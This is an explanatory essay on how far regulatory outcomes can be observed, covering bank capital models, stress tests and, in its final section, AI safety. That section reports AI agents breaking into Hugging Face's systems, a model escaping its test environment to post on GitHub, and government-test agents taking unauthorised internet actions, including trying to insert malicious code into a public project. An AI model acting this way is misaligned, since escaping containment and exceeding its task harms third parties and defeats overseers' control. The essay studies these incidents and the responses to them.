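Banks, like Chubu, calculate some of the figures that regulators use to judge them. From the late 1990s regulators let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed for their trading, and from 2007 for their loans as well. The models estimated losses on a bank's assets, mainly from recent experience, but not the risk that others would stop lending to the bank.

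Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mostly money from its owners. A bank with $100 of loans, $5 of capital and $95 of borrowed money can lose up to $5 and still repay its lenders in full. Owners usually prefer less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. Small depositors cannot easily monitor what a bank does with their money, so regulators set a minimum level of capital on their behalf.

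The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the main banking countries, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. The agreement sorted assets into a few classes with fixed weights, such as 100% for company loans and 50% for mortgages, and required capital of 8% of the weighted total. A $100 loan to a company therefore needed $8 of capital, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. A bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to the weaker company at a higher interest rate. Supporters of internal models wanted capital requirements to depend on the actual risk.

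### Checking a daily estimate

The Committee first allowed banks to use their own models in 1996, for losses on assets they trade. Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a given small share of days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99% is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

Regulators can check this figure, because a bank learns its profit or loss every day. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) tells banks to count "exceptions", the days in the past 250 on which they lost more than their estimate. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 a year. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. The required capital is at least three times the value-at-risk for a ten-day period, and the multiplier rises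 with the number of exceptions in the yellow zone.

| Share of days the model really covers | Expected exceptions a year | Chance of staying in the green zone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% |

A bank whose losses exceed its estimate twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of passing the Basel Committee's test in any year. The Committee admitted that no threshold would catch all the bad models without also flagging many good ones. It preferred an imperfect test to relying on supervisors' judgment alone.

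The test has two further gaps. Banks check a one-day figure, although the capital requirement uses a ten-day one, because traders change their positions too much in ten days for a fair comparison. The test also counts exceptions without measuring their size. Suppose a trader sells insurance that will cost the bank $100 million if an event with a 1 in 500 chance of happening each day occurs. Because the daily chance of a loss is below 1%, the position's 99% value-at-risk is zero. The bank has a 61% chance of having no exceptions in a year, and a single payout would still leave it in the green zone.

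### A once-in-a-thousand-years loss

Basel II, which the Committee agreed on in 2004, extended the use of models to loans. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD) and, under the advanced version, the share of the loan it would then lose (LGD). The capital required per dollar lent is

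K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × maturity adjustment

N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a score into a probability, and G is its inverse. R measures how closely the borrower's finances follow the economy. The Committee set R itself, between 12% and 24% for large companies, with lower values for riskier ones because they tend to fail for reasons specific to them. The N term gives the share of such borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. Multiplying it by LGD gives the loss, and the formula subtracts the average loss, which banks should cover from income and provisions. The maturity adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans.

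Suppose a bank makes two-and-a-half-year loans to large companies and would lose 45% of a loan if the borrower defaulted. It estimates a 1% probability of default, then revises its model and lowers the estimate to 0.5%.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Borrowers who default in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss per $100 lent | $6.31 | $4.40 |
| Less the average loss | $0.45 | $0.23 |
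| Maturity adjustment | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Capital required per $100 lent | $7.39 | $5.57 |

Halving the estimate cuts the capital requirement by a quarter. On $10 billion of such loans, the bank would need $182 million less capital, even though the borrowers were no safer.

No bank's history could test the 99.9% standard. By the rule of three, supporting it would take about 3,000 bank-years without a failure. Pooling banks would not help much, because they tend to fail in the same crises. The Committee said it chose such a high standard partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates.

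A supervisor can compare the 1% estimate with actual defaults, but the comparison is difficult because defaults cluster in recessions. Under the formula's assumptions, a large group of loans with a true average default rate of 1% would default at a rate below about 0.5% in half of all years. A bank that based its estimate on a few good years could, in good faith, arrive at half the true figure.

### Northern Rock

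Northern Rock was a mortgage bank in the northeast of England that grew by borrowing from financial institutions. According to *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009), its assets rose from £17.4 billion in 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, while ordinary customers' deposits fell from 60% of its funding to 23%. By then its assets were 58 times its common equity, the shareholders' stake, so a fall of less than 2% in asset values would have wiped out that stake.

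On June 29, 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British regulator, approved Northern Rock's use of its own models under Basel II. According to the bank's interim report, quoted in the personal blog post *Northern Rock* (2007), risk-weighted assets fell from about £33.9 billion to £18.9 billion, mainly because the weight on mortgages dropped from 50% to around 15%. At the basic rate of 8%, the capital requirement fell from £2.7 billion to £1.5 billion, about 1.3% of total assets. The bank raised its interim dividend by 30% and expected to return up to £300–400 million more to shareholders over the next three to four years. Its chief executive had earlier said that approval would mean "the next stage of our strategic development can start", according to MPA's *Rising rates blamed for profit warnings*.

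On August 9, two weeks after Northern Rock announced the dividend, short-term lending between financial institutions nearly stopped. The bank told the FSA about its funding problems on August 13. On September 14 the Bank of England announced emergency support, and depositors began to queue outside Northern Rock's branches. By then institutional lenders had been quietly withdrawing their funding for weeks. Between June and December the bank's wholesale funding, excluding long-term bonds backed by mortgages, fell from £26.7 billion to £11.5 billion.

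Northern Rock would have failed even if its approved model was accurate, because the model estimated how many homeowners would default, and few had. Even under Basel II, the main capital requirement depended on how risky a bank's assets were, not on how it funded them. The capital rules were therefore a case of means–ends decoupling, since a bank could comply with them and still be exposed to funding risk. The formula also assumed a well-diversified bank, but 90% of Northern Rock's assets were home loans. The Basel Committee left such concentrations to supervisors, who could ask for more capital.

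The lower requirement did not cause the run, because the bank canceled the dividend before paying it and most of its growth took place under the old fixed weights. The approval is better evidence of how the bank and its regulator saw the risk, since they agreed that the bank needed less capital weeks before it ran out of money. In early 2006, the FSA had also extended the time between its major reviews of the bank from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

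Accounts of Northern Rock's collapse divide the blame differently. In Bruni and Llewellyn's *The Failure of Northern Rock* (2009), the economist Marco Onado argues that the bank's capital and funding complied with the rules, so the rules were at fault. But Property Week, citing The Times, reports that the bank had broken a capital rule about six months before it collapsed and had not told its shareholders. The *Fifth Report* (2008) of the House of Commons Treasury Committee blamed the directors first, for a "reckless business model", and also held that the regulator, the FSA, had systematically failed in its duty. The directors could have changed their business model under any capital rule, but the FSA would have had good reason to stop them from pursuing it if it had looked at the bank's funding as closely as it looked at the credit model.

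The loans may also have looked safer than they were. In 2010 the FSA fined the former deputy chief executive £504,000 for misreporting mortgage arrears. Staff had left more than 1,900 loans out of the figures in early 2007. As in the Hamaoka case, the regulator received a calculation without all the data behind it.

Other banks met their requirements just as comfortably. Onado cites International Monetary Fund figures showing that ten of the largest American and European banks doubled their assets in five years, to €15 trillion, while their risk-weighted assets grew more slowly, to about €5 trillion. Their core capital was 7–9% of risk-weighted assets, against a minimum of 4%. Morris and Shin (2008) point out in *Financial Regulation in a System Context* that the American investment bank Bear Stearns was meeting its requirements when it collapsed in March 2008.

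### UBS's explanation to its shareholders

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, lost $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. Its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008) describes a failure in the bank's risk models. The bank had put much of the money into "super senior" securities, the slices of a pool of mortgage debt that lose money only after all the other slices are wiped out. Rating agencies gave these securities their top grade, AAA.

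UBS's value-at-risk model used a security's credit rating to decide which past prices to apply. The five years of prices for AAA securities came from a period of rising house prices and had barely moved, so even a very large holding added little to the bank's measured risk.

UBS also bought protection against the first 2–4% of losses on many of these holdings, then treated the holdings as fully hedged, with zero value-at-risk. Suppose it held $100 million of such securities with protection for the first $3 million of losses. If their price fell by 30%, UBS would lose $27 million on a position it had reported as riskless. The daily check could not reveal this risk until prices moved, and by then UBS owned the securities.

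A bank explaining its losses to its owners has reasons to blame a method rather than people, but the report also criticizes people's decisions. Traders could borrow cheaply from the rest of the bank, and their bonuses treated profit from this cheap borrowing the same as profit from skill. Risk managers relied on ratings without looking at the underlying mortgages. Either a better model or a closer look at the loans might have warned them.

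### Did banks shade their estimates?

Honest errors should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Three studies looked for errors that favored the bank.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, studies German banks' adoption of Basel II. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under fixed risk weights. Loans under the models defaulted at rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. These loans had lower reported risk than loans not yet moved, but they defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that loan officers knew the true risk. The financial crisis cannot easily explain a gap between loans at the same bank in the same years, although it did make many forecasts too optimistic.

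*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, by Plosser and Santos, compared American banks that had lent to the same company through a shared loan, looking at each bank's own estimate of the probability that the company would default. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Across whole portfolios, the estimates differed by up to a percentage point, enough to raise a bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets by as much as a third, for instance from 9% to 12%. Good-faith disagreement about a company does not explain why the banks that most needed low estimates tended to produce them.

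Trading risk shows the same pattern. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, examined the exceptions that large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe reported between 2002 and 2012. After a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had more than one extra exception in the next quarter, while an accurate model would be expected to produce about 0.6 exceptions a quarter in total. Underreporting was also more common when the whole financial system was under strain. Some of these exceptions may have occurred because markets moved too fast for any model, but the link with each bank's own capital remained after controlling for conditions that affected all banks.

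This is an example of Goodhart's law. A default estimate that a bank uses to price a loan has to be roughly right, or the bank loses money. Once the same estimate also sets the capital requirement, the bank gains from an estimate that is too low.

### The case for models

All three studies depended on the rules they criticize, because those rules required banks to record their estimates. Researchers could find the bias in those estimates because defaults and trading losses are frequent enough to compare with them. They could not test a fixed risk weight this way, because it is not a prediction.

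Many banks were already comparing their models with daily results before 1996, and the Basel Committee reported that these banks found the comparison useful. To get approval for credit models, banks also had to collect years of records on which borrowers defaulted and how much the banks recovered. Supporters argue that this improved lending decisions as well as compliance. It probably did in some banks, although nobody can observe how those banks would have lent without the models.

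Banks also exploit fixed weights. Onado traces much of the gap between Northern Rock's total and risk-weighted assets to the old rules, under which a bank could reduce its capital requirements by packaging mortgages into securities. European rules also gave bonds issued by euro-area governments a weight of zero, so banks could hold Greek bonds without any capital against them and without falsifying a risk estimate. Those bonds lost more than half their face value when Greece restructured its debt in 2012.

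A requirement that doesn't depend on risk, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, is hard to manipulate but gives a bank a reason to swap safe assets for risky ones that pay more. Models and simple ratios fail in different ways, which is a good argument for using both.

### Models with a floor

Regulators have since kept the models but added other limits. *Banking Crisis*, a report by British members of parliament, argued that the Basel rules had perhaps made things worse "by distracting the attention of leading experts". Mayes and Wood similarly suspected, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, that adopting Basel II had drawn attention away from funding. The parliamentary report also supported a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which the Basel Committee later set at 3%. Northern Rock's common equity had been 1.7% of its assets. Large banks must also hold enough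 easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Slightly more than 30 days passed between the freeze in August 2007 and the queues at Northern Rock.

For trading, regulators first added a second value-at-risk figure based on a period of market stress, which the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires. The Committee's newer standard replaces value-at-risk in the capital calculation with "expected shortfall", the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For the trader who sold insurance, the new measure is $8 million instead of zero. The daily check still uses value-at-risk because counting exceptions is easier than testing an average of rare losses.

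The most direct response to biased models is the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed on in December 2017. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the regulators' standard weights. Basel II gave ordinary mortgages a standard weight of 35%, so under this floor a bank holding only such mortgages could not have gone below about 25%, well above Northern Rock's figure of about 15%. The floor limits what a bank can gain from an estimate that is too low, even if supervisors can't tell that it is. But it also penalizes a bank whose loans really are unusually safe, and a bank can still understate its risk until it reaches the floor.

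The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 at 50%. It stands at 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with easier terms for some mortgages and for companies without a credit rating until the end of 2032. Britain has postponed its version to January 2027. It is due to start at 60% and reach 72.5% in 2030.

American regulators proposed a 72.5% floor in 2023 but began rewriting the proposal after fierce opposition from banks. The United States already had a stricter limit. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large banks that use models must also calculate their capital ratios with standard weights and meet their requirements on whichever result is worse.

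## Do bank stress tests show that a bank would survive?

A floor limits how far a bank can understate its risk, but it doesn't show what a crisis would do to the bank. In a stress test, a regulator tries to find out by describing a hypothetical crisis, estimating what each bank would lose in it, and working out whether the bank would have enough capital left.

### The steps of a test

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, tests the country's largest banks against a scenario every year. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed then runs each bank's loan and trading data through its own models to project two years of losses and income.

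Since 2020, a bank's stress test result has directly affected its capital requirement. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury during the first American test, explains the method in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). On top of the basic minimum, a bank must hold a "stress capital buffer" that covers the projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, and is at least 2.5%. The table shows an invented bank with $100 of risk-weighted assets and $12 of capital. It ignores tax and the extra requirements for the very largest banks.

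| Step | Result for the invented bank |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A deep recession with falling house prices |
| Loss models | $7 of losses, partly offset by $4 of income |
| Projected capital | Falls from $12 to $9 |
| Buffer | $3 for the fall plus $0.50 for dividends, or 3.5% |
| Pass mark | 4.5% minimum plus 3.5% buffer, or $8 |
| Consequence of dropping below it | Limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses |

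Every figure after the first row depends on the scenario and the models.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. A 1992 law had created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set their capital requirements with a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to build the test, which required the companies to survive a decade of bad housing conditions and large changes in interest rates. In 2002, in a series published by Fannie Mae, three prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" for companies that met this standard.

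Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually paid in $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO, their regulator, had estimated its default model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the old data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

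The scenario was also too mild. House prices in the scenario fell by 11%, compared with about 18% in reality, and they rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to default. Frame and colleagues reran the test with better inputs to see when it would have shown a problem.

| Version of the test | When projected losses first exceeded the legal minimum capital |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and house prices | Third quarter of 2008, as the companies failed |
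| Updated model, OFHEO's house prices | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| OFHEO's model, actual house prices | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with more variables, actual house prices | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The last version relies on a house price path that nobody had in 2006. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to predict the crash, though they criticize the assumption that prices would rise first. Even their best version showed the companies as healthy for most of the period, because OFHEO counted only loans already on the books. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A test in 2005 could have correctly predicted how every existing loan would perform and still given little indication of whether the companies would survive. GAO had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans, since any assumption about them would be speculative.

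OFHEO had reasons to leave the model alone. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone with the data to run the test, and any change had to go through public comment. Frame and colleagues argue that this turned the test into a "compliance exercise" and gave the companies less reason to invest in managing their own risks. Politics also mattered, because OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. The history of one weak regulator isn't enough to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of political pressure. Frame and colleagues could find the model's faults only because OFHEO had published its equations, but by then the companies had been under government control for years.

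### Why the 2009 test worked and the European ones didn't

In February 2009, when investors doubted that any large American bank was sound, the Treasury announced a test of the 19 largest. The scenario was a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected. In May the regulators published each bank's results. Ten banks had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of them raised the money from private investors within six months. Barr reports that bank shares recovered and that the cost of insuring the banks' debts fell to its level before the worst of the crisis.

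Other government support was also in place, so the test doesn't deserve all the credit. Banks that couldn't raise capital privately could get it from the Treasury, which Frame and colleagues consider critical to the test's success. A bank that has just raised billions because of the test, and can get more from the Treasury, is safer than the bank the test assessed, so its survival doesn't confirm the loss estimates.

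European regulators tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November the Irish government, overwhelmed by the cost of supporting its banks, had to accept an €85 billion rescue program. The following March the Irish central bank published its own test, for which outside specialists had examined the banks' loans. It concluded that four banks needed another €24 billion.

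The second European test, in July 2011, covered 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. The French-Belgian lender Dexia passed with a projected capital ratio of 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. In October the French, Belgian and Luxembourg governments broke it up and agreed to guarantee as much as €90 billion of its borrowing.

The clearest difference from the American test was severity. Investors mainly feared a default by a euro-area government, which neither European scenario included. In 2010 regulators marked down government bonds only if banks held them for trading, but banks meant to keep most of theirs. In December 2011 the European regulator required banks to value these bonds at market prices and reach a capital ratio of 9%, which left them about €115 billion short. The higher required ratio explains some of the increase in the shortfall, so the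 two figures aren't directly comparable.

The 2011 test's detailed figures on each bank's holdings of government debt were more useful than its pass-or-fail results, because analysts could use them to apply a harsher scenario than the official one.

Governments' limited ability to pay may explain the mild scenarios. If a regulator announces that a bank is short of capital and nobody can fill the gap, the announcement could start a run. American officials could use Treasury money to fill gaps, so they could report shortfalls with less risk of a run. Europe had no common fund for rescuing banks, and some of the governments that would have had to rescue them were in financial trouble themselves.

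A harsher scenario might not have exposed Dexia's weakness, however. Like Northern Rock, Dexia funded long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and it collapsed when lenders withdrew. The test measured whether losses would use up its capital, but Dexia ran out of funding first.

### When the results stop changing

The American tests became an annual routine, and their results became easier to predict. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) examined four rounds of published results and found that, for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses were "nearly perfectly correlated" between the two years. Part of the explanation, according to American Banker's *The Fed stress tests have become too predictable*, is that both the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets had stabilized.

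A stable result can be correct, because a sensible test should give much the same answer for a bank that holds the same loans as last year. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of losses, so it would still be perfect if every bank's losses had risen by half. But investors learn little from a result that anyone can work out from the previous year's, and Glasserman and Tangirala recommend more varied scenarios.

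Banks can also prepare for a predictable test. Barr recounts that in the late 2010s some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and on paper they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep replacing the contracts as they expired, at prices that rose as the recession approached. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Barr opposes making the test more predictable, so he has a reason to choose a striking example, and he doesn't say how many banks did it. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, which suggests that they can contain gaming when they have the discretion to respond.

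### The danger outside the scenario

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 after the Fed raised interest rates by about 4.5 percentage points in a year. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when rates were low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 per $100 once new bonds pay 4%. At the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its equity. When it sold other bonds at a loss, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day.

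Silicon Valley Bank had never been through the Fed's test. It had only recently grown large enough, and its first was due in 2024. An earlier test probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. Interest rates usually fall in a recession, and they fell in the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 and in one of the 2018 scenarios described by the Heritage Foundation (2019). Falling rates would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. Under the accounting rules, losses on bonds that a bank planned to keep also didn't reduce its official capital.

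OFHEO's much-criticized test did include rising rates, because the 1992 law required it. But the law capped them at 75% above their recent average. The yield on ten-year government bonds averaged about 1.5% in the last nine months of 2021, so a test run at the end of that year would have assumed a yield of at most about 2.6%. The actual yield was close to 4% a year later.

After Barr became the Fed's head of supervision in 2022, the Fed began running extra scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including a recession with high inflation. A regulator can test unfamiliar risks more freely when a surprising result won't raise a bank's capital requirement by billions of dollars.

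### Should banks see the test in advance?

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Fed over the secrecy of its models. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed publishing its models and scenarios for public comment. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board adopted the changes six to one at the end of September 2026, with Barr voting against.

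One argument for publishing the models is fairness, since a bank may have to hold billions more in capital because of a model it can't inspect, and the Fed has had no process for appeals. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, argues that public comment will also make the models more reliable, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, points to research suggesting that reasonable modeling choices can give very different results. If so, the Fed would struggle to defend a secret choice as the right one.

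Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he warns that banks would move into assets whose risk the models understate, and that they would object only to errors that raise their capital requirements.

Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a crisis, but the model projects 4% for one and 8% for the other. For a bank that holds equal amounts of both, the errors cancel out and the projection is right. Once the bank can see the model, it can switch entirely to the first kind, which lowers its projected losses to 4% even though it would still lose 6% in a crisis. It could also keep its loans as they are and complain about the 8%. If the Fed corrects that figure to 6% and nobody mentions the 4%, the projection falls to 5%, even though the correction was accurate.

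Preparing for a stress test does harm only where the test's model is wrong. A bank that avoids a loan because the model correctly rates it as risky has done what regulators want. The dispute is therefore partly about who will find the errors that favor banks. Academics and rival analysts might, but they have much less at stake than banks do.

Barr also expects banks to hold less capital. He calculates that three of the proposed models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change in how it projects banks' income to offset most of this, but Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new income model relies on the banks' own estimates. The Fed maintains that overall capital requirements won't change materially, but nobody can check that until banks have had time to respond to the published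 models.

The Fed expects averaging two years of results to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half, starting in 2028, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Swings would halve if results vary at random around a steady level. The change in a two-year average is half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago, and that difference is typically as large as the one between neighboring years. But averaging also delays the response to real changes in risk. If a bank takes on more risk and its projected loss jumps from 3% to 5%, its buffer reflects only 4% in the first year.

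The delay is already longer than that. In February 2026 the Fed kept buffers unchanged until it could use models that had gone through public comment. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this froze them at "outdated levels". In the June test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The banks may have become stronger or the test may have been easier, and the headline figure doesn't show which. Barr had described the proposed 2026 scenario as mild by past standards.

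Barr proposes instead to separate the test from the capital requirement. Fixed rules would set buffers high enough to keep total capital the same, and the Fed could then change its scenarios without publishing them for comment. Feldberg and Metrick (2019), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, similarly favor severe scenarios outside a crisis, to learn about new risks. The drawbacks are that the requirement would be less tailored to each bank, and that banks may take a test less seriously if little depends on it. On balance, Barr's design looks better for discovering dangers, though the case for a published model is stronger when the result is a legal requirement.

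### What a pass is worth

The American tests came closest to a real trial in April 2020, when unemployment passed 14%, well above the peak in the Fed's scenarios. The large banks survived, but government payments kept many households and companies paying their debts, so the episode is weak evidence of how accurate the projected losses were.

Regulators can still check the loss models against actual defaults, as they can with banks' own estimates. Frame and colleagues found that OFHEO's model underpredicted defaults even before the crash, so a yearly comparison would have given OFHEO a reason to update it. Regulators cannot check the scenario this way because it is a judgment about what might happen.

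How much a pass should reassure us depends on how likely a weak bank was to fail the test. Suppose 10 banks out of 100 would collapse in a crisis. A strict test flags eight of them, along with nine sound banks. Two of the 83 banks that pass are weak, so the risk for a bank that passes falls from 10% to about 2.4%. A lenient test flags only one weak bank and no sound ones. Nine of the 99 banks that pass are weak, so the risk falls only to about 9.1%. A pass on the strict test is more informative, but the test treats nine sound banks unfairly, so banks have a legitimate interest in how it works.

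The one bank that fails the lenient test, however, is certain to be weak. Although the European tests of 2010 and 2011 were poor evidence that Dexia or the Irish banks were safe, they gave good reason to doubt the few banks that failed even a mild scenario.

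## Which results of AI safety work can be observed?

People who work on AI safety try to prevent harms as different as online fraud and a man-made pandemic. Police and journalists can count some of these harms. Others first appear as near misses that few people outside the developer see, and a catastrophe that a safeguard prevents leaves nothing to observe.

| Harm | Current examples | Who can observe it |
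|---|---|---|
| Common harms | Fraud, AI-run break-ins, incidents in the news | Victims, police, journalists |
| Near misses and unexpected model behavior | A model that goes far beyond its task during a test | Mainly the developer or tester |
| Averted catastrophes | A biological attack that a safeguard prevented | Nobody |

### Harms that people can count

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints of online crime that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The bureau had never reported on AI separately before, so there is no trend yet. It warned that the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims have to file a complaint, and many can't tell whether the person who cheated them used AI.

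The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This figure and the group's estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the corresponding FBI figure, so the group probably scaled up the FBI's figures instead of finding more AI cases.

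Counts of AI incidents depend heavily on how they are collected. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, which collects news reports automatically in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which gives these figures, cautions that the AI Incident Database favors English-language media and prominent cases. Because far more people now use AI, incidents could also rise even as each use becomes safer.

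Media attention also shifts between topics. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall because editors have turned to other topics, even if the harm itself is growing.

Computer break-ins are harder to count than fraud because spies try to stay hidden. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a spying campaign that AI conducted almost entirely, which Anthropic reported in 2025. It also cites suspected Chinese attackers who reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber defense, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its short list is surely incomplete.

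Even with these gaps, researchers can test safeguards against common harms much as they tested workplace inspections. For example, a company could turn on a new scam filter for a random half of its users and compare their losses with everyone else's.

### Near misses inside companies

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A day earlier it had described a separate incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

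OpenAI's investigation found that the models had been trying to complete cybersecurity tests, and that training might have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior behind the break-in. During one training run, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that such signs appeared before the break-in. Like the rust in the filters at Davis-Besse, they may look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, but nobody outside OpenAI had a chance to interpret them.

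The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also had a near miss that month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond their task, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

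These figures are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and mistakes in the setup made some of the tasks seem impossible. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions.

AISI learned from the incident as supporters of precursor reporting hope organizations will. It decided that evaluators must justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it began building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Staff noticed the incident only because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, so AISI is checking past tests for similar behavior it may have missed.

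AISI chose to publish all this. A company has more to lose from publishing, and an incident with no outside victim is easier to keep quiet. Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

### Catastrophes that did not happen

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). If no such attack occurs in the next five years, the safeguards may have stopped one. But the public record would be the same if nobody had tried, if someone had tried and failed in the laboratory, or if a would-be attacker had found the same information elsewhere.

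All three of Wijen's sources of opacity apply here. Causal complexity is severe, because an attack depends on materials, skill and intent as well as the model, and researchers often can't trace how a model gets from a question to an answer. Practice multiplicity arises because developers test in different ways. Bengio and colleagues note that the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, vary with who is on the team, its instructions and which tools the model can use. Two companies can therefore search in very different ways and both report that they found no serious risk.

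Behavioral invisibility arises because AI companies keep much of their training data and many internal test results private. Some also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders may therefore not know what a company did or which model was involved.

Nuclear engineers and bankers also have trouble assessing the risk of rare disasters, but they have more evidence. Engineers can combine the measured failure rates of pumps and valves, and they have studied several real meltdowns. Banks have data on decades of defaults and several financial crises. AI developers have no past catastrophe to calibrate their risk estimates against, and their models change so fast that an uneventful year with one is poor evidence about the next. Bengio and colleagues say that developers, unlike engineers in mature safety-critical industries, can't yet give robust, quantified assurances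 that a system will avoid a specific harmful behavior.

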